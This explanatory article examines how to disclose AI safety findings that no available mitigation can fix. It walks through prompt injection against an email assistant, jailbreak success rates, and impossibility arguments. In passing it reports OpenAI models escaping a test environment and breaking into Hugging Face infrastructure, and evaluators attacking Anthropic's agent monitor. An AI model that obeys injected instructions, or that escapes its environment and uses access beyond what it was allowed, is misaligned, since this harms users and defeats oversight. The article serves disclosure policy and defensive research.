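# Disclosing AI safety findings that no available mitigation can address

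## What is a non-actionable safety finding?

AI evaluation tests AI systems to learn what they can do and how they fail. A safety finding is a documented test result that shows a risk in a system, such as that a chatbot will help with a crime despite safeguards against doing so, or that an automated assistant will act on a stranger's orders. When someone discovers a security weakness in ordinary software, the maker usually issues a repair, according to the remediation guidance of CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of such weaknesses. Risks in AI systems sometimes go unrepaired, because nobody knows how to repair them or because the person who hears of the risk cannot carry out the repair. A finding is non-actionable when the person told has no available step that would materially reduce the risk.

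An evaluator with such a finding has to decide whether to report it, to whom, and in how much detail. The norms of security research help only partly, because they developed over about thirty years around flaws that someone could fix.

### Who tests AI systems, and for whom

An evaluator is anyone who tests an AI system for risks. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort evaluators by their independence from the company that provides the system. First-party evaluators work in-house, second-party evaluators work under contract to the company, and third-party evaluators have no contract with it, though the boundaries between these categories are not always clear. The evaluator's position largely determines who hears of a finding first. An employee tells a manager, and a contractor tells the client under terms the client helped write. An independent researcher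 can tell anyone but usually has less access to the system.

Outside evaluators are starting to get more access to AI developers' systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside testers have so far worked through an API, the interface that other programs use to send requests to a model. In March 2026, however, an employee of METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and a second group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. Even on site, the investigators could not query the model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI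 have since promised independent evaluators this kind of inside access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also commits its signatories to external evaluation, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Inside access shows evaluators more, but it also depends more on the developer's cooperation, which matters when a finding is unwelcome.

### Flaws, hazards and residual risk

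*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a reporting system of the same name, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. The paper defines both "hazard", the term safety engineers use, and "vulnerability", the term security professionals use, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. "Flaw" is the broadest term because it requires neither an attacker nor any harm so far.

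The earlier *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design, and counts a model's known limitations as part of its scope. A developer who cannot remove a weakness could therefore list it in the documentation as a known limitation, and it would then arguably no longer count as a flaw. The definition in *FLARE-AI* has no such exception for documented limitations.

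A flaw class is a general weakness, while a flaw instance is one specific input or case that shows it. A developer may be able to block an instance quickly without fixing the class. Similarly, CERT/CC notes that a software vulnerability report often describes a single path to the vulnerable code when an attacker could reach it by others.

A fix is a change to the system that removes the flaw. A mitigation is any step that lowers the chance or size of the harm, including restricting the system or withdrawing it from use. Residual risk is the risk that remains with all current mitigations in place. CERT/CC's guidance treats mitigation advice, such as an instruction to disable a feature, as at best a temporary measure until a full fix arrives, but some AI flaws may have no full fix.

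### Find, notify, fix, publish

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw first tells the system's maker privately, then publishes the finding after an agreed or fixed period called the embargo.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases, adapted from an international standard. Someone discovers a vulnerability and reports it to the vendor, or to a third-party coordinator if necessary. An analyst checks the report and ranks it against others. The vendor then develops and tests a remediation plan, ideally a patch. The parties publish the vulnerability and the plan, and the people who run the software then apply the remediation.

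Without a fix, the disclosure process fails at remediation, which also disrupts the two later phases. The public notice should describe a vulnerability and a plan for dealing with it, but there is no plan, and the people who run the software have nothing to install. The length of the embargo is also hard to set, because an embargo is meant to give the vendor time to finish a repair, and nobody can say how much time would be enough.

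Software security already has a rule for disclosing unfixed flaws. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from October 9 of that year it would disclose vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch or workaround existed, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* retains the rule. CERT/CC defends disclosure when no fix is available by saying that, without responsible disclosure, the people who discover vulnerabilities often feel they must publish to coerce the vendor into acting. This defense assumes a vendor who could act but has not. CERT/CC also extends its schedule for threats that require hard changes, such as changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. Since harder changes get longer extensions, this exception, taken to its limit, would delay disclosure of an unfixable flaw forever.

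A finding can be published in part. An existence notice is a public statement that a flaw exists and what it can cause, without the details needed to exploit it. Tiered disclosure gives some recipients more detail than others. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that participants in an expert workshop favoured tiered disclosure for models of AI risk, with general insights going to a wide audience and detailed scenarios to trusted technical bodies.

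### An assistant that reads email

Suppose an evaluator tests an assistant that reads and summarises a user's email, and drafts and sends replies. The evaluator finds that a stranger can hide instructions in an incoming message and that the assistant will follow them as if the user had written them. The stranger could make it forward private correspondence, for example, or delete a message before the user sees it. Hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that it follows them, is called prompt injection. The developer retrains the model on the evaluator's examples, but the evaluator soon finds others that work. No known retraining removes the weakness, because of how such models handle text.

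Whether this finding is non-actionable depends on who hears it. The developer builds the model, and the deployer puts it into a product, here a mail service. The user is the person whose mailbox the assistant reads, perhaps a doctor. An affected third party, such as a patient who writes to that doctor, bears the effects without using the system. The table lists what each of them, and a government, could still do.

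| Recipient | Retrain | Restrict | Stop using | Prepare | Regulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can try; no known method works | Limit the actions the model may take unsupervised | Withdraw the model | Monitor for attacks; fund research | No |
| Deployer | Only with access to the model's training | Remove the power to send mail, or require the user's approval | Switch the feature off | Warn customers; plan for a breach | No |
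| User | No | Change settings, if the deployer offers any | Yes | Keep sensitive matters out of the mailbox | No |
| Affected third party | No | No | No, having never started | Use another channel, if they know the risk exists | No |
| Government | No | Order restrictions, where the law allows | In its own offices | Warn public bodies; plan for large-scale abuse | Yes |

The patient's row has only one step left, and it depends on knowing that the doctor uses such an assistant, which patients seldom will. The finding may well be non-actionable for the patient, but the mail service could sharply reduce the danger by removing the assistant's ability to send mail.

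Taken literally, the definition leaves few findings non-actionable for a developer that runs a model on its own servers, because withdrawal counts as a mitigation and the developer can always switch the model off. People who call a finding non-actionable for such a developer are usually considering only mitigations that keep the product on sale.

People who cannot fix a flaw may still be able to use information about it. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a model that an independent auditor certified as unbiased but that is later found to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. Members of that group and the model's users must then adjust how they use it, whatever the vendor does. Governments, by contrast, can bind every developer at once. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's stated aim to share information with authorities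 when a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The developer decides what that information includes.

Whether a finding is actionable also depends on when it is made. The mail service could easily leave out the sending function before launch, but a year later its customers may rely on it in their daily work. If a researcher publishes a training method that works, the finding becomes actionable for the developer at once, but a deployer who cannot retrain the model has to wait for the new version. A developer can also lose options over time. Once it has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

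### Five ways to be without a fix

The scales that security teams use to classify available fixes are rather coarse. CERT/CC's *Remediation Level* has four values: official fix, temporary fix, unofficial workaround, and "unavailable". The last covers both vulnerabilities that have no solution and those whose solution is impossible to apply. The level is also assigned to the vulnerability itself, regardless of who is asking. For AI findings, at least five situations are worth distinguishing because they call for different responses.

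A finding may be non-actionable because a fix is impossible. Failed attempts cannot establish this, because it is a claim about every change anyone could make to the system. It requires an argument from how the system works, and usually a statement of which functions the system must keep. For example, preventing an assistant from reading email would protect it from hidden text in email, but would also make it a different product.

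The email assistant, as described, belongs to a weaker category, in which no fix is known. Developers have tried and failed to find one, but someone may succeed next year. Cattell and colleagues point out that traditional software vulnerabilities have clear steps for fixing them, whereas a problem in a machine-learning model may call for retraining the model, modifying its architecture or redefining its purpose. A developer can try these options for a long time without learning whether a fix is possible.

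Some findings have only a partial remedy. Suppose a filter stops nine hostile emails in ten. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of twenty gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A filter that stops 99 in 100 lowers this to about 18 percent. The figures are invented and real attempts are not independent (an attacker who learns from failures will do better), but they show how a filter that stops most single attacks can still leave a large risk over many attempts. The recipient can act on the finding by using the filter, but the risk that remains is non-actionable.

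A remedy may also exist but be judged too costly. The mail service could require the user to approve every action, but the company may decide that nobody would buy the result. Calling the finding non-actionable then means accepting the company's own judgment that the remedy costs too much, although part of the risk falls on the patient, who had no say in the decision. Software vendors make such decisions publicly. The standards body OASIS maintains a format for security advisories, and one type of advisory in that format must include an action statement for every affected product. "No fix planned" is an acceptable statement, and the worked example concerns products at the end of their supported life. Some finders respond to a refusal by dropping the embargo. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows the coordinated timeline to lapse once a vendor states that it does not intend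 to fix the flaw or issue an advisory.

Finally, a remedy may exist that this recipient cannot apply. The doctor cannot change the assistant's permissions if the mail service offers no such setting. This is the most hopeful of the five cases, since the evaluator can tell someone else. Finding the right person can be difficult, because developers build general-purpose models into many products, often without the public's knowledge, and the same flaw often appears in several companies' models. Longpre and Appel propose a coordination centre to pass reports along the supply chain, since existing channels mostly leave that work to the finder.

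There are several objections to disclosing findings that no one can fix. Disclosure may help attackers. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* says that knowledge of a vulnerability can "increase adversarial advantage" if the people running the system have no recourse. Disclosure may also worry people without giving them any way to reduce the risk. It may expose the discloser to legal action, and participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe asked what protection people have if they reveal a risk before a mitigation is in place. Evaluators may lose access to the systems they test, since much of that access depends on the developer's consent. The main argument for disclosure is that people have a right to know about a risk they bear, even if they can't remove it.

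## Are some flaws in AI systems really beyond repair?

Two recent works use mathematics to argue that the safeguards on language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, have limits that no fix could remove. In one of them, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025), a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026.

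### What Vassilev proved

Vassilev uses "guardrail" to mean almost anything that holds an AI system to its operator's policy, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, screening prompts and answers, requiring approval before an action, and monitoring. He models every guardrail as a "checker", a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof establishes it. The guardrails are finite because somebody has to write them down, but users could type infinitely many prompts. The system is secure if attackers cannot force it to act on prompts that are unacceptable under the policy.

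According to the theorem, every checker C misses some true statement T about the unacceptable prompts, meaning that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every proof p. Vassilev adapts the argument from Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can lengthen one with harmless text and it stays unacceptable.
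2. Pick a number n and take the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Suppose the checker can verify the statement for at least one of them. A programmer could then write a search that goes through all prompts and proofs in order of length, stops when the checker accepts a proof, and outputs the prompt in question.
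4. This search program is short. Its text is the same for every n, apart from n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down (20 bits for a million). Its length is about c + log₂ n for some constant c, and that is less than n once n is large.
5. A program shorter than n bits would then output a prompt that no program so short can output. Because of this contradiction, the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

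Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any policy, but the proof supports this only indirectly. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about how short a program could produce the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that. A filter that refused every prompt would also be finite, and nothing would evade it, though the product would be useless. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that no finite set of rules can separate harmful requests from the harmless ones the system has to answer. Vassilev argues for this informally, from the ambiguity of language. A question about how people break the encryption that banks use might come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the wording may not reveal which. This makes the premise plausible, but the proof does not establish it.

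The theorem also assumes an idealised system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Real models can take in only a limited amount of text at once (the context window), so the number of possible prompts is finite, and a complete table of right answers exists in principle. Vassilev has a second theorem for this case, which assumes far fewer rules than possible prompts. He adds that testing every string that fits in a modern context window would take more resources than Earth has. For real systems, this practical obstacle seems more important than the logical one.

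Even on Vassilev's own reading, the proof shows only that some bypass exists. It doesn't include a method for constructing one or an estimate of the resources needed to find one. In NIST's account of the work, he recommends that developers keep searching for new hostile prompts, update the guardrails against each one, and plan to limit the damage from successful attacks. The aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. If developers achieved that, even a flaw that nobody can remove might pose little risk in practice.

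*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) takes a different approach, using cryptography. It shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is possible to construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell hostile prompts from harmless ones. The result applies to specially constructed models and to external filters that cannot inspect the model's workings. It leaves open whether a model could be trained to make that distinction itself. Neither work proves that any particular commercial product has a flaw beyond repair.

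### Why prompt injection persists

The email assistant's obedience to strangers has a more specific explanation. A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all arrive in that sequence. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are only more tokens for the model to interpret.

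In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with an older flaw. Programs use the language SQL to query databases, and in an SQL injection attack the database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction. Current language models have no equivalent protection because they have no internal boundary between instructions and data to enforce. Developers can train a model to favour its operator's instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for signs of an attack. David C regards all of these as attempts to add that distinction to a technology that does not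 make it, and thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

This argument applies to current models, but a future design might keep instructions and data apart. "No fix is known" is therefore still the right description of the email assistant's flaw, although the argument explains why retraining keeps falling short.

OpenAI came to a similar view the same month. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it unlikely ever to be fully solved. Atlas is a browser whose AI agent can read pages and act on the user's behalf. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in the agent. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a hostile email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive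 instead. OpenAI trained the agent against the attacks it had found, released the new version to all Atlas users, and plans to continue this cycle.

The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but OpenAI is responsible for fixing a technical flaw in the agent. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, disputes the claim that a defence which works 99 percent of the time is good enough because no security fix is perfect. He replies that properly separated SQL queries give full protection, and that if a programmer makes a mistake, correcting it restores that protection. A measure that stops 99 percent of prompt injections never gave full protection, so correcting a mistake in it cannot restore full protection.

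### How often attacks still succeed

Measured attack success rates have fallen a long way since the end of 2025. Most public figures are for Anthropic's Claude models. The table collects figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Gray Swan is a security firm that builds benchmarks from attacks on AI agents. The tests use different attacks and numbers of attempts, so only the last three rows are directly comparable.

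| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 20.0% | thespacelab.tv |
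| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 5.5% | thespacelab.tv |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | thespacelab.tv |

Repeated attempts help attackers, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. With a 4.7 percent success rate per attempt, an attacker making 100 independent attempts on Opus 4.5 would have about a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The measured figure was 63 percent, probably because nearly every attack failed on some tasks while attacks on others succeeded quickly.

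Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026. In Anthropic's own agent safety tests, the model improved most at resisting prompt injection. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In a test of browser use, attacks succeeded 3.7 percent of the time against the model alone. With Anthropic's safeguards on, none succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. One safeguard scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out.

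Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real use, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The scenarios are not a random sample, and real attackers adapt to new defences. A low score on the Gray Swan benchmark shows resistance to its 1,130 distinct attacks, but an attacker who studies the new model may find others. Even a low success rate matters at scale. At 0.2 percent per attempt, someone who sent one hostile email to each of 10,000 mailboxes could expect about 20 successes.

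Evidence about other developers is thinner. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the spring of 2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single injection score, for one kind of task, and Google published no injection test. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figure from October, which means that nearly three in 100 attacks succeeded. PromptArmor, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem, claims in *FrontierBreach* that attacks succeeded against frontier models from every provider.

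Recorded harm from prompt injection remains limited. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a foundation that ranks software risks, still puts prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications. Low incident counts could mean that attacks are rare or that victims do not notice them.

These results move the email finding from having no known fix towards having a partial remedy, at least for deployers who can switch models. In 2025 an evaluator could reasonably have told a mail service that no available model resisted determined attackers. By late 2026 the service could choose a better model and add safeguards, both of which would materially reduce the risk.

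### Flaws in published weights

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, one change can reach every user, as OpenAI's update to Atlas did. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a better version, but the old copies keep working on other people's machines. The developer also loses most of its other defences, because filters and monitoring are separate programs that anyone with a private copy can leave out. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that attackers on such a model have full access to its workings, and that developers cannot mitigate its vulnerabilities after release.

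Old versions of ordinary software also stay in use, but the people who run them are usually the ones at risk from their flaws, so they have a reason to update. The same is true of prompt injection in a model with published weights. A mail service that built its assistant on such a model would want the improved version, and a warning would help it. Jailbreaks are different because the person running the model may want the harmful output. Someone who wants help with a weapon will keep the version that gives it. The developer cannot fix this kind of flaw after publishing the weights, so the decision that matters is whether to publish them.

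### Weaknesses that stay open for years

Machine-learning systems have long been vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs, often images with changes too small for a person to notice, that cause a system to misclassify them. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied adversarial examples for image classifiers for over a decade with little progress towards robust systems. A flaw can therefore remain in deployed systems for years even if nobody has proved that it can't be fixed.

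Conventional computing has its own examples. Security researchers consider Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, unpatchable in general. The Border Gateway Protocol, which is used to route traffic between networks on the internet, is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. Sinha and colleagues write that in both cases the industry blocks known exploits, makes attacks harder, and builds several layers of defence. In 2025 they thought that AI systems were not yet so entrenched and that developers still had a chance to standardise on safer designs.

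The researchers also propose a way to record such weaknesses, modeled on two lists that security professionals already keep. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes general types of mistake, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) numbers each specific vulnerability in a specific product. Sinha and colleagues would treat an unpatchable AI weakness as a class, like a CWE entry, and each specific implementation of an attack as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE entry.

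For the email assistant, the class would be "the assistant follows instructions in incoming mail", and an instance would be one message that makes it forward private correspondence. If the developer retrains the model and that message stops working, the evaluator can close the instance but should leave the class open. Otherwise the developer can truthfully announce that it has fixed the reported problem, and its customers will reasonably conclude that the assistant is safe to use with email from strangers.

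The distinction also helps evaluators avoid overcounting. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research suggesting that many successful attacks may be the same attack repeated. A thousand reported instances sound much worse than one, but a developer might be able to address them all with one change.

One difficulty with the proposal is that classes vary in breadth. OpenAI described its Atlas update as a response to "a new class of prompt-injection attacks", which is much narrower than prompt injection as a whole. A developer can fix a narrow class completely without fixing the broader one. A report that a class is fixed therefore means little unless it defines the class in terms that an outsider could test.

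### Can developers fix jailbreaks?

Some people who test models professionally are much more optimistic about repair. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several large developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. They want developers to open proper channels for reporting jailbreaks, and the case for those channels is stronger if reports lead to repairs.

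According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google does not think disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave seem to contradict Vassilev and the NCSC mostly because they are discussing different things. Vassilev's theorem covers all possible prompts, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave are discussing a particular jailbreak that someone has reported. Vassilev himself recommends updating the guardrails whenever someone finds a new hostile prompt, which is roughly what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to do. Nor do they claim that developers have eliminated jailbreaks as a class. One of them took part in research that used simple, public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal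 jailbreaks, which work across a wide variety of harmful requests, in two of four frontier models.

The NCSC's argument is about prompt injection, which is probably harder to block than a jailbreak. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model produces something forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon, and a filter can check the answer for that content however the user phrased the question. Prompt injection often produces an action that would be proper if the user had asked for it. For example, forwarding an email is part of the assistant's job, and it is wrong in this case only because someone other than the user gave the instruction. A developer's success against jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that it could also stop prompt injection.

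Sources disagree about how well a block carries over to attacks the developer has not seen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make their claim about a few examples in passing and give no figures. The research Zorz describes points the other way for prompt injection, since agents that trained on more attacks became easier to hijack. Both could be right, because one concerns jailbreaks and the other agents, and results may depend heavily on how varied the examples are. But it would be unwise to assume that any developer with a few examples can block a whole class of attacks.

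Current models vary widely in how well they resist attacks. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) covers a study of 15 models from five developers, in which Cisco's researchers continued the conversation after a refusal. These attacks succeeded about 8 percent of the time against the most resistant model and 88 percent against the least. Claude models fell between 11 and 16 percent, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 73 percent. No model resisted everything, as Vassilev would expect, but a tenfold difference between products on sale at the same time is hard to explain if nothing can be done. The developers of the least resistant models can act on a finding about jailbreaks, because competitors have already achieved much lower rates.

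A better test of a claimed fix would measure how hard it is to find the next bypass. After a developer blocks a reported jailbreak, a new team could try to find another in the same class, and the developer could report how many hours or attempts it took. If the effort required rises with every round, the developer is approaching the state that Vassilev recommends, where attackers no longer have the resources to continue. If the team finds a slight variation that works by the next morning, the developer has blocked little more than the reported jailbreak.

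### Restriction and withdrawal

All of these arguments concern whether a model can reliably tell good instructions from bad ones. A deployer can avoid depending on that ability, as the mail service would by no longer letting the assistant send mail. David C recommends safeguards of this kind and passes on the rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger shouldn't be able to send mail from a doctor's account, so neither should an assistant that is reading a stranger's message.

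Attackers who had 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded 57.1 percent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with safeguards, but never in the constrained coding environment, even without safeguards. Sometimes the restriction is only a setting. In Cisco's study, turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of attacks, but the mode is off by default.

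Restrictions do make these products less attractive. OpenAI advises people to use the Atlas agent without logging in to their accounts when the task allows it, and to give it narrow tasks rather than broad discretion over their email. An agent used this way is safer, but it can do less of the work that OpenAI advertises. The Decoder concluded, based on OpenAI's own admission, that using agents for banking or confidential documents at all is hard to justify. David C argues more generally that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

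A flawed system can also be withdrawn, even if it is a leading product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. The main exception is a model with published weights, though each deployer can still stop using its own copy.

When a developer that controls its own model reports that no mitigation is available, this usually means that none is compatible with the product the developer wants to sell. The evaluator should ask which restrictions the developer considered and why it rejected them.

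## Does publishing a flaw without a fix help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing a flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers when a fix exists, because defenders can install the fix and what attackers learned soon stops being useful. Without a fix, attackers may gain a working method while defenders gain only a warning. Whether publication then helps attackers more depends on how likely they were to find the flaw anyway, and on how much people can reduce their losses by restricting the system or using it less.

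### When secrecy protects people

True information can do harm, although people commonly presume that spreading knowledge is good. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *types of information hazards*, summarizes his definitions of several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard occurs when drawing attention to something increases the risk, even if people already know about it.

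Announcing that a flaw exists without giving the details needed to exploit it avoids the data hazard, but can still create idea and attention hazards. An attacker who learns that a certain kind of attack works knows what to try. The idea behind a familiar class of flaw, such as prompt injection, is already public, so another notice mostly draws more attention to it.

Bostrom's categories describe the harm but don't settle when it outweighs the benefit. The legal scholar Peter Swire took up that question in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He starts from a disagreement between computer security specialists, who hold that "there is no security through obscurity," and soldiers, who learn that "loose lips sink ships." Swire calls the two camps open source and military. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) explains that he traces their disagreement to different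 assumptions. Programmers assume that software flaws will come out anyway, and that other programmers will improve the code once they know. An army assumes that it can keep the location of its land mines secret, and that it would learn little from outsiders by publishing a map.

Much of the difference comes from how attacks happen. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), distinguished first attacks from repeated ones and considered how much attackers learn from each attempt and whether they share it. Secrecy protects best against a first attack. A soldier who discovers a mine by stepping on it can't try again, but someone attacking a program can easily try thousands of times and then tell others what worked.

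By these criteria, secrecy should protect AI systems rather poorly, because anyone can send a chatbot one prompt after another, learn from each answer and post the results. But the programmers' case for openness also relies on repair, which is impossible while no fix is known. Both secrecy and openness may therefore fail for such a flaw. Swire ranks his factors only as high or low, so his model doesn't show which failure would be worse.

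Swire later separated the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. The distinction matters when a developer asks an evaluator to stay silent about an unfixed flaw, because silence may protect users from attackers but also protects the developer's sales.

### Why fixes may be scarcer in AI

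In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) observed in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that OpenAI's critics also borrowed from that field. Teams that published similar models argued that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that such arguments depend on conditions that often hold for software but may not hold for AI, and they set out those conditions.

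Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it themselves or hear of it from each other. Another research group might also publish it, but Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard that possibility and ask what they would want the whole field to do. This is sensible advice for an organisation writing a policy, since otherwise every group could justify publishing on the grounds that another group would. It is less useful for estimating the effect of a single publication, because attackers will soon have the finding anyway if another group is going to release it next month.

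Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. This depends on whether they follow and understand the research, how much else the attack requires, and whether they can use defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detector, to improve an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made code widens this zone to include people with very little skill. The exact text of a jailbreak probably does the same, since using it only requires copying it.

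Defenders benefit from publication if they learn something new. Reporting a particular weakness is valuable when a system has many hidden ones, but warning about a single obvious danger is redundant. Defenders must also be able to understand and use the information, and publication helps more if it leads more people to work on a solution.

All of this helps only if an effective solution is possible. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a superficial change could remove the weakness or it lies in the system's foundations, whether defenders can detect an attack, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. Someone must then spread the solution. A website's owner can change its code for every visitor at once, but replacing the locks on buildings across the world requires a great many people to act at their own expense.

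Software flaws are relatively easy to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Threats from biology and nuclear engineering are much harder to defend against. When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, there was still no vaccine against HIV, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better bunkers against a nuclear attack.

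Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits by imitating people. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. People usefully recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. A detector might catch fake voices, but it could require surveillance of calls and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

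Shevlane and Dafoe write about research that people could misuse, such as a better text generator. A flaw that an evaluator finds in a product differs in an important way, because a developer that hosts its own model can distribute a fix as easily as a website's owner can. But the developer has no fix to distribute for a non-actionable finding, so Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason for caution still applies.

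### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows how these factors interact. All its numbers are invented. Let p be the probability that attackers hold the flaw if the evaluator publishes nothing, and q the probability that they hold it after publication. Let s be the share of the loss that people avoid once someone tells them, for instance by switching off a feature. If attackers with the flaw would cause a loss of L, the expected loss is pL under silence and q(1 − s)L after publication. Publication lowers the expected loss when

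q(1 − s) < p, which is the same as s > 1 − p/q.

Counterfactual possession determines p, the amount of detail largely determines how far q exceeds p, and the defenders' options determine s.

| Chance that attackers have the flaw anyway (p) | What the evaluator publishes | Chance after publication (q) | Share of the loss people must avoid (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Existence notice | 0.65 | More than about 8% |
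| 0.6 | Full detail | 1 | More than 40% |
| 0.1 | Existence notice | 0.15 | More than about 33% |
| 0.1 | Full detail | 1 | More than 90% |

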